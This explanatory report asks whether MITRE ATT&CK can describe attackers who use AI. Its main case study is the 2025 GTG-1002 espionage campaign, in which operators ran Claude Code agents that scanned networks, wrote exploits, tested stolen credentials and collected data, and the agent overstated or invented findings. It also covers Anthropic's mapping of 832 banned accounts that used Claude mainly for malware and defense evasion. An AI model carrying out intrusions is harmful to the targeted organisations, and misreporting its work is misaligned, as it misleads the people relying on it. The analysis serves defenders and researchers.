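# Can existing taxonomies of attacker behavior describe attackers who use AI?

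## What attacker behavior taxonomies record

A taxonomy of attacker behavior is a catalogue of what intruders do to computer networks, with a standard name and number for each behavior. The best known is MITRE ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge), which the MITRE Corporation, a US nonprofit research organization, publishes for free. Security teams use it to write up break-ins, compare groups of attackers and check which of these behaviors their monitoring would detect. When MITRE began the catalogue in 2013, attackers were people running tools and malware. Some attackers now hand part of the work to AI models, and the current release has an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. How well the catalogue can describe such attackers depends on what MITRE designed it to record.

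### A common vocabulary

Two teams that have seen the same intruder may never realize it if they describe the intruder's behavior in different terms. *Adversary Models*, a Portland State University course page, points out that one analyst may write "lateral movement" (moving from one compromised machine to others inside the same network) where another writes "network pivot", and nobody can then match findings across cases.

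MITRE originally created ATT&CK to give its own staff shared terms for exercises on a live part of its network, according to the catalogue's design document, *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018). One team imitated known attackers and another tried to spot them, both using the same list of behaviors. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics. The Enterprise catalogue, which covers ordinary company networks and cloud services, now has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for version 20, released in October. Mobile devices and industrial control systems have separate catalogues. In a 2022 survey that MITRE (2026) cites, more than 80% of North American organizations rated ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security operations strategy.

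A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and one technique can serve several tactics. Each technique has its own ID, such as T1087 for Account Discovery. A sub-technique is a narrower form of a technique, and its ID adds a suffix to the technique's ID. For example, PowerShell (T1059.001) is a sub-technique of Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059).

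The level below techniques and sub-techniques is the procedure, the particular way one attacker carried out a technique in one case. Procedures have no IDs. MITRE describes them in a sentence or two of free text, and one procedure can involve several techniques. Defenders often need this level most. In *The Kill Chain Rises from the Dead*, Howard (2026) argues that techniques and sub-techniques are usually too generic to turn into a preventive rule, and that public reports seldom give enough detail about procedures.

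Version 20 of MITRE's Enterprise catalogue also has 178 group entries, 842 software entries and 57 campaign entries. A group entry lists the techniques that a named set of attackers has used over the years. A campaign entry lists the techniques seen in one operation, and a software entry lists those that one tool or piece of malware performs. Under the rule that Strom and colleagues set out, a group's page should show only what its members did directly. Whatever malware does without the attacker's involvement belongs on the software page, with a link between the two. To apply this rule, an analyst has to tell the operator from the tool. An AI model that picks the next machine to attack is software doing what used to be the operator's job.

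### How a technique gets in

MITRE is selective about which new attacker methods get an entry. Entries describe actions from the attacker's point of view, are based on observed use, and have a level of detail that lets a defender connect the action to a countermeasure. Evidence of use comes mostly from public reports of real intrusions. MITRE may also accept evidence from unpublished incidents, or a method that security testers have published but nobody has yet seen an attacker use. It does not accept leaked or classified material.

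Faced with a new behavior, the editors can create a technique, create a sub-technique or widen an existing entry. They weigh six factors:

- the objective the behavior serves;
- the actions that make it up;
- who uses it, and whether different groups use it differently;
- what it requires or changes on the target system;
- what a defender would need in order to detect it;
- what would prevent it.

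A new behavior normally goes into an existing entry if attackers carry it out, and defenders counter it, in much the same way as the behavior already recorded there.

The design document uses SQL injection as an example, in which an attacker slips database commands through a badly secured web page. The method is common, attackers are known to use it, and automated tools exist for it. MITRE still filed it under Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) rather than giving it its own entry, because it is one way of exploiting flawed software and its many forms do not differ much in how defenders detect or prevent them. Process Injection (T1055), which hides malicious code inside a legitimate running program, does have its own entry, because related methods leave different traces and so give defenders different chances to catch them.

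By the same test, a phishing email that a model wrote belongs under Phishing (T1566), because it reaches the same inbox, much the same controls can stop it, and the recipient has to make the same mistake. None of the six factors concerns the attacker's skill or whether a person chose the step. Leaving these details out makes sense for a catalogue whose main purpose is to help people build defenses.

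### What defenders do with it

Many teams use ATT&CK to measure detection coverage by marking the techniques their tools can detect and looking for gaps. Strom and colleagues warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist. It includes looking up a computer's network settings because intruders do that, but administrators do it every day, so an alert each time would be useless. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, add that two products can both cover a technique without catching the same threats. The three commercial products they studied covered between 48% and 55% of techniques. When rules rated low or medium risk were excluded, coverage fell to about 25%.

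ATT&CK also lets analysts compare groups. Because techniques do not depend on any particular tool, an analyst can identify those that two groups share and focus defenses on them. Many groups use the same techniques, so techniques are a poor guide to who was behind an attack, and Strom and colleagues advise against attribution based on them alone.

In adversary emulation, testers imitate a known attacker on their own network to see whether the defenses respond. They perform the techniques in a logical order and vary how they carry out each one, according to MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview*, which describes MITRE's product evaluations. A list of techniques doesn't include the order or the variation, so someone has to reconstruct both from incident reports. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts only 14 hand-built scenarios in the evaluations'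 public library over six years. The paper's own system, which uses a language model, took a little over three minutes on average to write and correct a plan.

### Mapping an incident

Mapping means assigning technique IDs to the actions described in an incident report. Here is an invented report of three sentences:

An employee of a shipping firm opened an emailed spreadsheet, and its macro started PowerShell, which downloaded a second program. Within an hour the intruder had listed the accounts in the firm's Windows domain, copied passwords from the computer's memory and used one to log in to a file server over Remote Desktop. That night the intruder packed the server's finance folder into an archive and uploaded it to a cloud storage service.

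An analyst might map it like this:

| Sentence | Action | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email with a spreadsheet attached | T1566.001 Spearphishing Attachment | Initial Access |
| 1 | Employee opens the spreadsheet | T1204.002 Malicious File | Execution |
| 1 | Macro starts PowerShell | T1059.001 PowerShell | Execution |
| 1 | Second program downloaded | T1105 Ingress Tool Transfer | Command and Control |
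| 2 | Domain accounts listed | T1087.002 Domain Account | Discovery |
| 2 | Passwords copied from memory | T1003 OS Credential Dumping | Credential Access |
| 2 | Login to the file server | T1021.001 Remote Desktop Protocol | Lateral Movement |
| 3 | Finance folder taken | T1005 Data from Local System | Collection |
| 3 | Folder packed into an archive | T1560 Archive Collected Data | Collection |
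| 3 | Archive uploaded | T1567.002 Exfiltration to Cloud Storage | Exfiltration |

The analyst chooses the most specific entry that the evidence supports. The report does not specify which part of memory held the passwords, so the analyst maps the behavior to the parent technique, T1003. MITRE advises analysts to record a procedure under either the technique or the sub-technique, never both, and not to assume a technique that the report does not state.

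Analysts could still choose different IDs. A second analyst might add Valid Accounts (T1078) for the stolen password. A third might assume that the intruder read the finance folder over the network and choose Data from Network Shared Drive (T1039) instead of T1005. Real reports usually describe fewer techniques per sentence than these three sentences do, but many of their sentences still need more than one ID. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) found two or more techniques in 40% of the sentences that contained any.

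### How often mappers agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between two annotators with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the study by Ryan and colleagues, two annotators labeled sentences from 83 incident reports and reached an average kappa of 0.68 across 114 techniques, but only after they reviewed 981 sentences with low agreement. Even then, 49 of the techniques fell short of the researchers' quality threshold of 0.7. *CTI2TTP* (2026) reports a somewhat higher kappa of 0.76, measured before disputed cases were settled. Checking someone else's mapping does not seem much easier than making one. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers judged whether 147 existing mappings were correct, and their weighted kappa was 0.67.

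Scores around 0.7 conventionally count as "substantial" agreement, but annotators can still differ considerably on a single case. *CTI-HAL* (2025) gives an average of 0.70 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, for reports about the espionage group APT29. On one of those reports, one annotator made 22 annotations and the other made 19, but only 11 matched by one method of comparison.

These annotators followed a protocol. Security vendors label their detection rules by individual judgment, and they agree far less. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats for which at least two of the three products they studied had dedicated rules. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a single technique, and only one threat had identical labels across products. Some of the disagreement arises because the rules look for different behavior by the same malware, but vendors also label the same behavior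 differently. One logged command would have triggered a rule in all three products. Two vendors labeled their rules Access Token Manipulation, while the third chose two other techniques. In another case, two vendors had nearly identical rules, but one interpreted the behavior as remote control of the machine and the other as data theft. The researchers considered both labels reasonable. A MITRE staff member told them that such diversity might even be good. That is reasonable if the labels only help an analyst understand an alert, but it makes counts of techniques less reliable.

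How well language models identify techniques varies widely with the model and the material. The best of the seven open models that Ryan and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V2.5 from 2024, had an F1 score of 0.22 out of a maximum of 1. F1 penalizes both missed and wrongly asserted techniques. In *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026), a model-based system found 46% of the techniques that human annotators had marked in 105 reports, but only 19% of the techniques it proposed were right. In *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), three models had a much higher F1, 0.71, when given sandbox reports, which are automatic records of what a malware sample did on a test computer. Such records probably leave less to interpretation than prose does. But all three models missed masquerading (disguising a malicious file or program as a legitimate one), a technique labeled in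 21 of the 45 reports.

The human answer is not always a firm standard either. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) describes a report on the Lyceum group that ended in a table of eight techniques. ATT&CK lists exactly those eight for the group based on that report, so its contributor had probably copied the table. A model that read the report without the table returned 11 technique IDs, two of which matched. The researchers attributed the mismatch largely to the model inventing techniques, though a vendor's own table may also be incomplete.

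Mappings also become outdated because MITRE revises ATT&CK twice a year. Bergeron and Robbins (2025) note in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* that work built on one version tends to stay tied to it. In version 19, released in April 2026, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), so a mapping from 2025 may use a tactic that no longer exists. For these reasons, a difference of two or three IDs between two published mappings is weak evidence that the attackers differed. It is safer to ask what kinds of information a mapping can hold.

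### ATLAS and F3

ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems and some attacks that use them, structured like ATT&CK. The AI system is typically the target, as when an outsider manipulates a company's chatbot. An intruder who uses a chatbot to help break into an ordinary network mostly does things ATT&CK already lists. MITRE maintains ATLAS with help from industry, partly through its Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The center's Secure AI project has added techniques, countermeasures, case studies and a way to filter techniques by maturity.

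F3, the Fight Fraud Framework, is MITRE's catalogue of fraudsters' tactics and techniques. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense presents it as a shared structure that fraud and cybersecurity teams can use to describe incidents and relate events to one another. The teams need it because ATT&CK covers computer networks, and a fraudster who persuades a clerk to pay a false invoice may never enter one. Strom and colleagues had expected their method to produce separate models for fields outside ATT&CK's scope, such as misinformation.

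### Four questions for each case

If a language model had chosen the file server in the shipping firm's break-in and typed every command, the table would look the same, apart from any of the AI-related techniques MITRE has added since 2024. Four terms help describe what the table would leave out.

Uplift is what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same attacker could do without it. Autonomy is the share of an operation's decisions and actions that a model takes without human input. An operation can involve a lot of one and little of the other. A novice who copies a model's advice line by line may gain a lot of uplift even though the model has no autonomy, while an expert who leaves a model to run a routine search overnight may gain little uplift from a highly autonomous model. Orchestration is choosing, ordering and launching the steps of an attack, whether a person or a model does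 it. A model needs scaffolding to orchestrate an attack. Scaffolding is the code and tools built around the model that let it act, keep state and carry out many steps.

Each documented case of AI-assisted attack can then be put to the same questions.

1. Does each action have an ID? MITRE adds behavior only once there is evidence for it, so a new method may have no entry yet, or may disappear into a broad one.

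2. Does the record keep order and speed? The report on the shipping firm had "within an hour" and "that night", and neither phrase has a place in the table. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has a separate format, Attack Flow, for connecting the steps of an incident, but a plain list of techniques has no sequence.

3. Does it show whether a person or a model decided? The nearest thing in ATT&CK is the division between group pages and software pages, which separates what attackers did themselves from what their malware did unattended.

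4. Does it show what the attacker could have done without AI? This calls for a comparison with an attack that never took place. Logs from the victim's network cannot supply it, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as the attacker's earlier operations or conversations with the model.

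## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic found that hackers were breaking into organizations' networks with Claude Code, its programming agent, which can run commands as well as write code. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organizations affected. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

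MITRE and Anthropic have since separately mapped the campaign to ATT&CK. Anthropic's report describes which steps the operators took and which they left to Claude, so readers can check how much of that division of labor the mappings record.

### Operators and agents

The group built a framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the framework had Claude attack it, often in parallel with other targets. Claude split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and handed them to other instances of Claude. These instances used hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software. Most of the tools were open-source programs that professional security testers also use, including network scanners and password crackers. The group's own programming was mainly for connecting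 these tools.

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. After the operators chose the targets, Claude mapped each target's systems and looked for weaknesses. It then wrote code to exploit a weakness, tested whether it would work and reported back. In one example, this phase took Claude one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Inside a network, Claude collected credentials and worked out which systems each one opened. At one technology company, it searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value. Throughout, it kept notes that let the operators resume an interrupted campaign or pass it to a colleague. Anthropic believes the group later handed its access to other teams.

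The operators kept three kinds of decision for themselves. They approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorized the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and decided which data to take and keep. In a shorter post about the case, Anthropic estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign.

Operators also had to check Claude's work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

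### Where the 80 to 90% comes from

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. It bases this estimate on the operation's tempo, number of requests and pattern of activity. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was analyzing stolen material, since a model explaining things to a person writes more.

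This is good evidence that the operators weren't simply asking a chatbot for advice and typing in the answers, but it is weaker evidence for a percentage. Anthropic hasn't published the calculation or defined a unit of work, so a routine scan might count the same as a decision to break into a government agency. The report's two timed examples allow a rough check. In the second, a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. In both examples, the operator's share of the total time was between 1% and 14%, which roughly fits the estimate, though time spent is a poor measure of who made the important decisions.

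The figure also depends on what it is a percentage of. Anthropic's report applies it to "tactical operations", while the shorter post applies it to the whole campaign. Neither seems to count the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, calls that work the hardest part of the system and "human intensive" in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Counting the work of building the framework would lower Claude's share, perhaps by a lot.

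It is also unclear how much of the orchestration Claude did. The report describes Claude breaking attacks into tasks, but it also describes "orchestration logic" in the framework that tracked progress and managed the change from one phase to the next. Requests that arrive several times a second can't have been typed by hand, but they could have come from a loop that a programmer wrote in advance, with Claude filling in each step. The 80 to 90% figure is probably closer to a share of the actions than of the decisions.

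### Doubts about the report

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report had no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as malicious internet addresses) that defenders can search for. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. Sharing them privately may help the recipients, but it doesn't let outsiders check Anthropic's account.

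Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. The report has no comparison that would answer this question of uplift. The closest evidence is Klein's estimate that the same work would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. That is an estimate of labor saved, and it doesn't show that AI let the operators do anything beyond their own skills. They were presumably very skilled already, since they could build such a framework.

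In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, two academics doubted how autonomous the campaign was. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen described a "hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions, and thought existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and NYU, agreed that the attacks themselves were trivial, but argued that critics who stopped there had missed what was new, that AI largely drove the orchestration. Lawfare made the related point that open-source tools were exactly what one would expect in such an operation. The headline of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic,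 Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) uses "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", a more cautious label than Anthropic's "AI-orchestrated".

Beaumont and Wilkes can both be right. If every technique was familiar, a defender who only wants to know what to detect loses little by treating GTG-1002 like any other intruder. Wilkes thinks the way the techniques were combined is new.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, argued that a Chinese state group that wanted to stay hidden would probably build its own system instead of using Claude, so this one may have wanted attention. (In a later case, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found a Chinese-speaking attacker using a Chinese model, DeepSeek, as an autonomous operator.) Klein defended the attribution, citing overlaps with earlier Chinese state operations and targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State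 Security. The operators also mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he couldn't disclose all the evidence.

### MITRE's entry, phase by phase

Anthropic's report did not map the campaign to ATT&CK, an omission Forrester regretted in *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*. In April 2026, MITRE added a mapping to ATT&CK version 19 as campaign entry C0062. The entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, listed 26 techniques and sub-techniques as of August 2026. The version 20 notes show only patches to existing Enterprise campaigns. MITRE uses patches for typos, links and metadata, so the list has probably stayed the same.

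MITRE's page lists the techniques alphabetically, so Account Discovery comes first, although Claude could query a victim's account tables only after gaining access to the victim's systems. The table below rearranges the 26 entries by matching MITRE's descriptions to the phases in Anthropic's report. The middle column comes from Anthropic.

| Phase | Operators' part | MITRE's entries |
|---|---|---|
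| 1. Setup and choice of targets | Choose targets and start the framework | T1588.002 Tool; T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence; T1584.004 Server |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Very little | T1595.001 Scanning IP Blocks; T1595.002 Vulnerability Scanning; T1592.002 Software; T1592.004 Client Configurations; T1590.004 Network Topology; T1046 Network Service Discovery |
| 3. Finding and exploiting weaknesses | Approve exploitation | T1587.004 Exploits; T1190 Exploit Public-Facing Application |
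| 4. Credentials and lateral movement | Review credentials and authorize access to sensitive systems | T1552.001 Credentials In Files; T1078 Valid Accounts; T1078.003 Local Accounts; T1049 System Network Connections Discovery |
| 5. Data collection | Approve what to take | T1087 Account Discovery; T1136.001 Local Account; T1213.006 Databases; T1005 Data from Local System; T1119 Automated Collection; T1082 System Information Discovery; T1083 File and Directory Discovery; T1016 System Network Configuration Discovery; T1074.001 Local Data Staging; T1567 Exfiltration Over Web Service |
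| 6. Documentation | None | T1683 Generate Content |

The setup phase's three entries cover the hacking tools, the access to Claude and the servers. None describes the framework that connected these components, even though Klein considered it the hardest part to build.

For the second phase, MITRE's tactics are a misleading guide to the order of events. Reconnaissance normally comes before a break-in and Discovery after it, but MITRE files both the map of the network's topology and the details of databases and other valuable systems under Reconnaissance. In Anthropic's report, Claude gathered both from inside a network that the group had already compromised. MITRE may have chosen Reconnaissance because Anthropic's heading for that phase is "Reconnaissance and attack surface mapping".

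The third phase is the easiest to map. Claude found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests for them, and wrote an exploit for it. MITRE classifies writing the exploit under Exploits and using it under Exploit Public-Facing Application. Between these steps, an operator read Claude's report and approved the attack, but no entry covers that approval.

The fifth phase has the most entries, ten of the 26. Anthropic also found the most extensive autonomy in this phase, with human review only at the end. But the phase has so many entries mainly because ATT&CK has many separate techniques for looking around a computer and collecting data from it, and an intruder working by hand would use the same ones.

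### How Anthropic's mapping differs

Anthropic published its own mapping in June 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) count 30 techniques for GTG-1002, across 13 of the 14 tactics in version 18 of ATT&CK. They give the group their maximum risk score of 100.

The difference between 26 and 30 means little. MITRE's 26 entries belong to 22 parent techniques, and Guru and colleagues use "techniques" and "sub-techniques" interchangeably for one of their totals, so the two counts may follow different rules. Generate Content was also new in version 19, so Guru and colleagues couldn't have used it.

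The difference in tactics is harder to dismiss. MITRE's entries fall under eight tactics, or a couple more if one counts every tactic that Valid Accounts can serve, and none fall under Execution, Command and Control, Lateral Movement or Impact. Version 19's split of Defense Evasion can't account for a gap that large.

MITRE's entry lists no Lateral Movement techniques, which is odd because its summary of the campaign mentions lateral movement. Guru and colleagues name only three of the 30 techniques they list for GTG-1002, and MITRE's entry has none of the three. Two are Lateral Movement techniques: SSH (T1021.004), a standard way of logging in to another machine, and Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210). The third is Archive Collected Data (T1560).

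This is probably because MITRE had less information. Every procedure in its entry cites the November 2025 report, which describes Claude testing stolen credentials on internal systems but never mentions SSH. Only Anthropic's June study describes Claude collecting SSH keys and cloud access tokens, using them to move through the victim's cloud systems, and compressing tens of thousands of records. Analysts aren't supposed to assume unstated techniques, so MITRE was right to leave out SSH, and it classified the movement between systems under Valid Accounts. MITRE may have left out Execution for a similar reason, since the November report describes Claude running commands without specifying the command interpreter.

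The June study also casts doubt on one entry that MITRE did include. MITRE describes the stolen data leaving "over Claude" and files this under Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567), a technique for sending data out through a legitimate online service. In Anthropic's later account, a person directed the final download to the attackers' own machine, so a different exfiltration technique might fit better.

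### The tool servers and the notes

Two of MITRE's entries fit poorly even with the November report as the only source. One is Compromise Infrastructure: Server (T1584.004), which covers attackers who take over somebody else's server and use it in their operations. MITRE writes that the group "operated dedicated penetration testing servers", but nothing in Anthropic's report suggests that the group had hijacked them. Acquire Infrastructure (T1583), which covers machines that attackers buy or rent, would fit better.

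The word "server" may have added to the confusion. An MCP server is a program that provides tools to a model, and it can run on the same computer as the model's agent. Guru and colleagues describe Claude Code running on a machine with Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and using hacking tools attached as MCP servers. These servers were part of the scaffolding, and the custom code that connected them could have been classified under Develop Capabilities (T1587), which covers tools that attackers build for themselves. As it stands, someone counting groups that hijack servers would include GTG-1002, and someone looking for groups that build agent frameworks would have no ID to search for.

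The other poor fit is Generate Content (T1683), where MITRE files Claude's automatic notes on the attack. Hermes Codex, an unofficial guide to ATT&CK, describes the technique as producing text, audio and video for phishing. Phishing content is meant to deceive a victim, but Claude's notes were for the operators and for Claude itself. They recorded which services it had found, which credentials it had collected and how far each attack had progressed, so a campaign could continue across several days without a person having to reconstruct what had happened. Filing the notes under the same label as phishing text obscures their purpose, which was to keep track of the system's state.

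MITRE also classifies the notes under Local Data Staging (T1074.001), which covers gathering stolen data in one place before removing it. However, the report describes the structured files as a running log of the operation.

### Where Claude's role appears

Twenty-three of the 26 procedure descriptions name Claude Code, so the entry makes the group's use of AI clear. It gives much less information about what Claude decided. The grammatical subject of all 26 is "the adversary", who "used", "tasked" or "leveraged" Claude Code. Only the description under Automated Collection (T1119) states that Claude worked "without human direction". The technique's name doesn't show this, since it also covers a simple script that copies every spreadsheet it finds. One other description, under Exfiltration Over Web Service, mentions that a person reviewed and approved a step. The campaign summary adds that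 the agents worked "with minimal human involvement".

Even the free text can attribute a decision to the wrong actor. In Anthropic's report, Claude tested stolen credentials against internal APIs, databases, container registries and logging systems, and determined on its own which credentials gave access to which systems. MITRE's description under Valid Accounts lists the same systems, but it has "the adversary" logging in and doesn't mention Claude.

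MITRE also publishes the entry as a file for ATT&CK Navigator, its tool for coloring techniques on a chart. Each of the 26 techniques has an ID, a color, a score of 1 and a comment containing the procedure text. The file has no field for time, order or who made the decision. A program that compares campaigns by ID will ignore the comments, including the phrase "without human direction".

### Two attackers, one list

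An invented example, loosely based on the database theft in Anthropic's report, shows how much a taxonomy can leave out. A team of three people under a leader attacks a company, and a year later one operator with an AI agent attacks it too. Each starts with a stolen password for a local account on a database server.

| Technique | Human team | Operator with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| T1078.003 Local Accounts | Monday, 10:00. The leader tells a colleague to log in. | 14:00. The agent logs in. |
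| T1087 Account Discovery | Tuesday. A colleague lists the accounts and discusses them with the leader. | 14:02. The agent lists the accounts and picks out the administrators. |
| T1136.001 Local Account | Monday, 10:20. The leader wants a backdoor account at once, in case the password changes. | 14:05. The agent creates a backdoor account modeled on an administrator's. |
| T1213.006 Databases | Wednesday. An analyst reads through the tables and chooses two. | 14:20. The agent searches every table and chooses two. |
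| T1074.001 Local Data Staging | Thursday. The analyst gathers the files in one folder. | 14:40. The agent gathers the files in one folder. |
| T1567.002 Exfiltration to Cloud Storage | Friday. The leader approves the upload. | 15:10. The operator reads a summary and approves the upload. |

Both incidents produce the same six IDs. The lists don't show that the team created its backdoor before looking at the accounts and the agent did so afterward. They also don't show that people made every choice in the first attack, while a person made only the last choice in the second.

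The lost timing would matter most to the company. In the first attack, its security staff have four days to notice an unexpected account before any data leaves, but in the second they have only 65 minutes. A coverage chart would show the company equally well prepared for both, even if its staff review new accounts only once a day.

An analyst who knew about the agent could add Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007) to the second list, as MITRE did for GTG-1002. But the victim's logs might not show the agent, and the ID records only that the attackers obtained an AI tool. If someone on the human team had asked a chatbot to tidy up a script, the first list could include the same ID, and the two lists would match again.

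## Anthropic's mapping of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic published the GTG-1002 case because it was unusual. To see what more ordinary misuse looks like, the company's researchers mapped 832 accounts it had banned from Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues published the results in June 2026, along with a new way to score each account's risk. They concluded that neither an attacker's skill nor the number of techniques they use is a good guide to risk, and that ATT&CK had no ID for the behavior of the most dangerous attackers.

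Much of the same data appears in Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the US telecommunications company's annual Data Breach Investigations Report. Verizon analyzed 793 accounts over 11 months, and Anthropic then extended the period to 12 months. The *2026 DBIR* gives some details about the data that Anthropic's study lacks, and its conclusions are less alarming.

### How accounts became lists of techniques

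Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. The researchers summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques, under all 14 tactics in that version. About 99% of the observations matched techniques in the Enterprise catalogue, and the rest matched techniques in the one for mobile devices.

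Each observation probably records that an account used a technique at least once, since the average is just under 17 observations per account and the median account used 16 techniques. If so, an account that wrote one malicious program would look the same in the data as an account that wrote fifty.

We can't infer much about how much ATT&CK misses from the fact that all 13,873 observations fit its categories, because the study's design partly guaranteed that fit. Anthropic banned other accounts during the year and chose these 832 because it knew enough about their activity to map it. The researchers then extracted only techniques from the summaries, which excluded anything that wasn't a technique.

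Guru and colleagues don't specify whether people or a model extracted the techniques, and they give no rate of agreement between mappers. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026), which compares 29 automated extraction methods on public reports about three well-known campaigns, suggests what kinds of errors to expect. About a third of the misclassifications confused two techniques under the same tactic. Such errors wouldn't change Anthropic's totals for each tactic, but the other misclassifications could move observations from one tactic to another. The methods also did better when they could combine several reports on one campaign, whereas Anthropic worked from one summary per account. An error of two or three percentage points would matter a lot for lateral movement, which 6.5% of the accounts used Claude for, but hardly at all for malware development, where the share was more than two-thirds.

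### Mostly preparation

Most accounts used Claude to build and disguise tools. The table lists the most common techniques Guru and colleagues report, with process injection and lateral movement for comparison.

| Behavior | ID | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Developing capabilities of any kind | T1587 | 69.0% |
| Developing malware | T1587.001 | 67.3% |
| Obfuscating files or information, so that security software does not recognize them | T1027 | 64.7% |
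| Taking data from a local system | T1005 | 55.9% |
| Impairing defenses, such as antivirus software | T1562 | 54.9% |
| Process injection | T1055 | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement | Whole tactic | 6.5% |

Defense Evasion was the most common tactic, with 84.4% of the accounts using Claude for it. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, and fewer than 12 used it with remote services such as Remote Desktop or SSH. Lateral Movement, Privilege Escalation, Exfiltration and Impact together made up 8.7% of all observations. Attacks on cloud infrastructure and on Active Directory, which manages accounts in Windows networks, were less common than in ordinary intrusions. Guru and colleagues infer that attackers rely on models mainly before they get into a network.

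More than half the accounts in the table have Data from Local System (T1005), which is something an intruder does on a victim's computer. It would be strange if so many attackers were stealing files from compromised machines while so few moved around inside networks. The likely explanation, which comes from Verizon, is that the mapping counted accounts that used Claude to write code for a technique as well as accounts that had Claude carry out the technique as an agent. A request for a program that copies saved passwords could therefore be counted as T1005 even if nobody ever ran the program. Guru and colleagues describe process injection in the same way, as writing malicious code that "could be injected" into legitimate processes.

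So an ID in this dataset can mean something different from the same ID in one of MITRE's campaign entries. T1005 in a campaign entry means that the attackers took data from a victim, but in Anthropic's data it may mean only that someone wanted software that could do this. ATT&CK handles this difference by giving groups and software separate pages, but Anthropic's mapping combines them. An account whose user asked for a script and one whose agent searched a live network can end up with the same IDs, although the model had no autonomy in the first case and perhaps a great deal in the second.

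Even specialists can misread the entry for T1005. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) work for Vectra AI, a company that sells network detection. In *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, they describe T1005 as pulling data from "the attacker's own systems", but Guru and colleagues mean compromised systems.

A missing ID is ambiguous too. As far as Anthropic could tell, the other 778 accounts did not use Claude for lateral movement, but some of the people behind them may have moved through networks by hand. The median of 16 techniques counts only techniques that involved Claude. GTG-1002 ran nearly its whole operation through Claude, so its list of 30 techniques is probably much closer to complete than most others.

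### The ARiES risk score

Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 with a measure they call the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It has three components:

- **Threat (0 to 35 points)** covers how clearly the user intended harm, how skilled the user was, any matches with threat intelligence and any attempts to avoid detection. Claude itself grades the skill, based on the user's prompts and use of tools.
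- **Vulnerability (0 to 35 points)** covers how much the model could contribute to the harm requested and how risky the interface is. Agentic coding tools and the API, which lets other software call the model, get the most points because they can automate actions.
- **Impact (0 to 30 points)** covers the actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's safety classifiers and investigators.

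The second name is a little confusing because in cybersecurity a vulnerability is usually a weakness in the victim's systems. Here it means what the model and its interface make possible.

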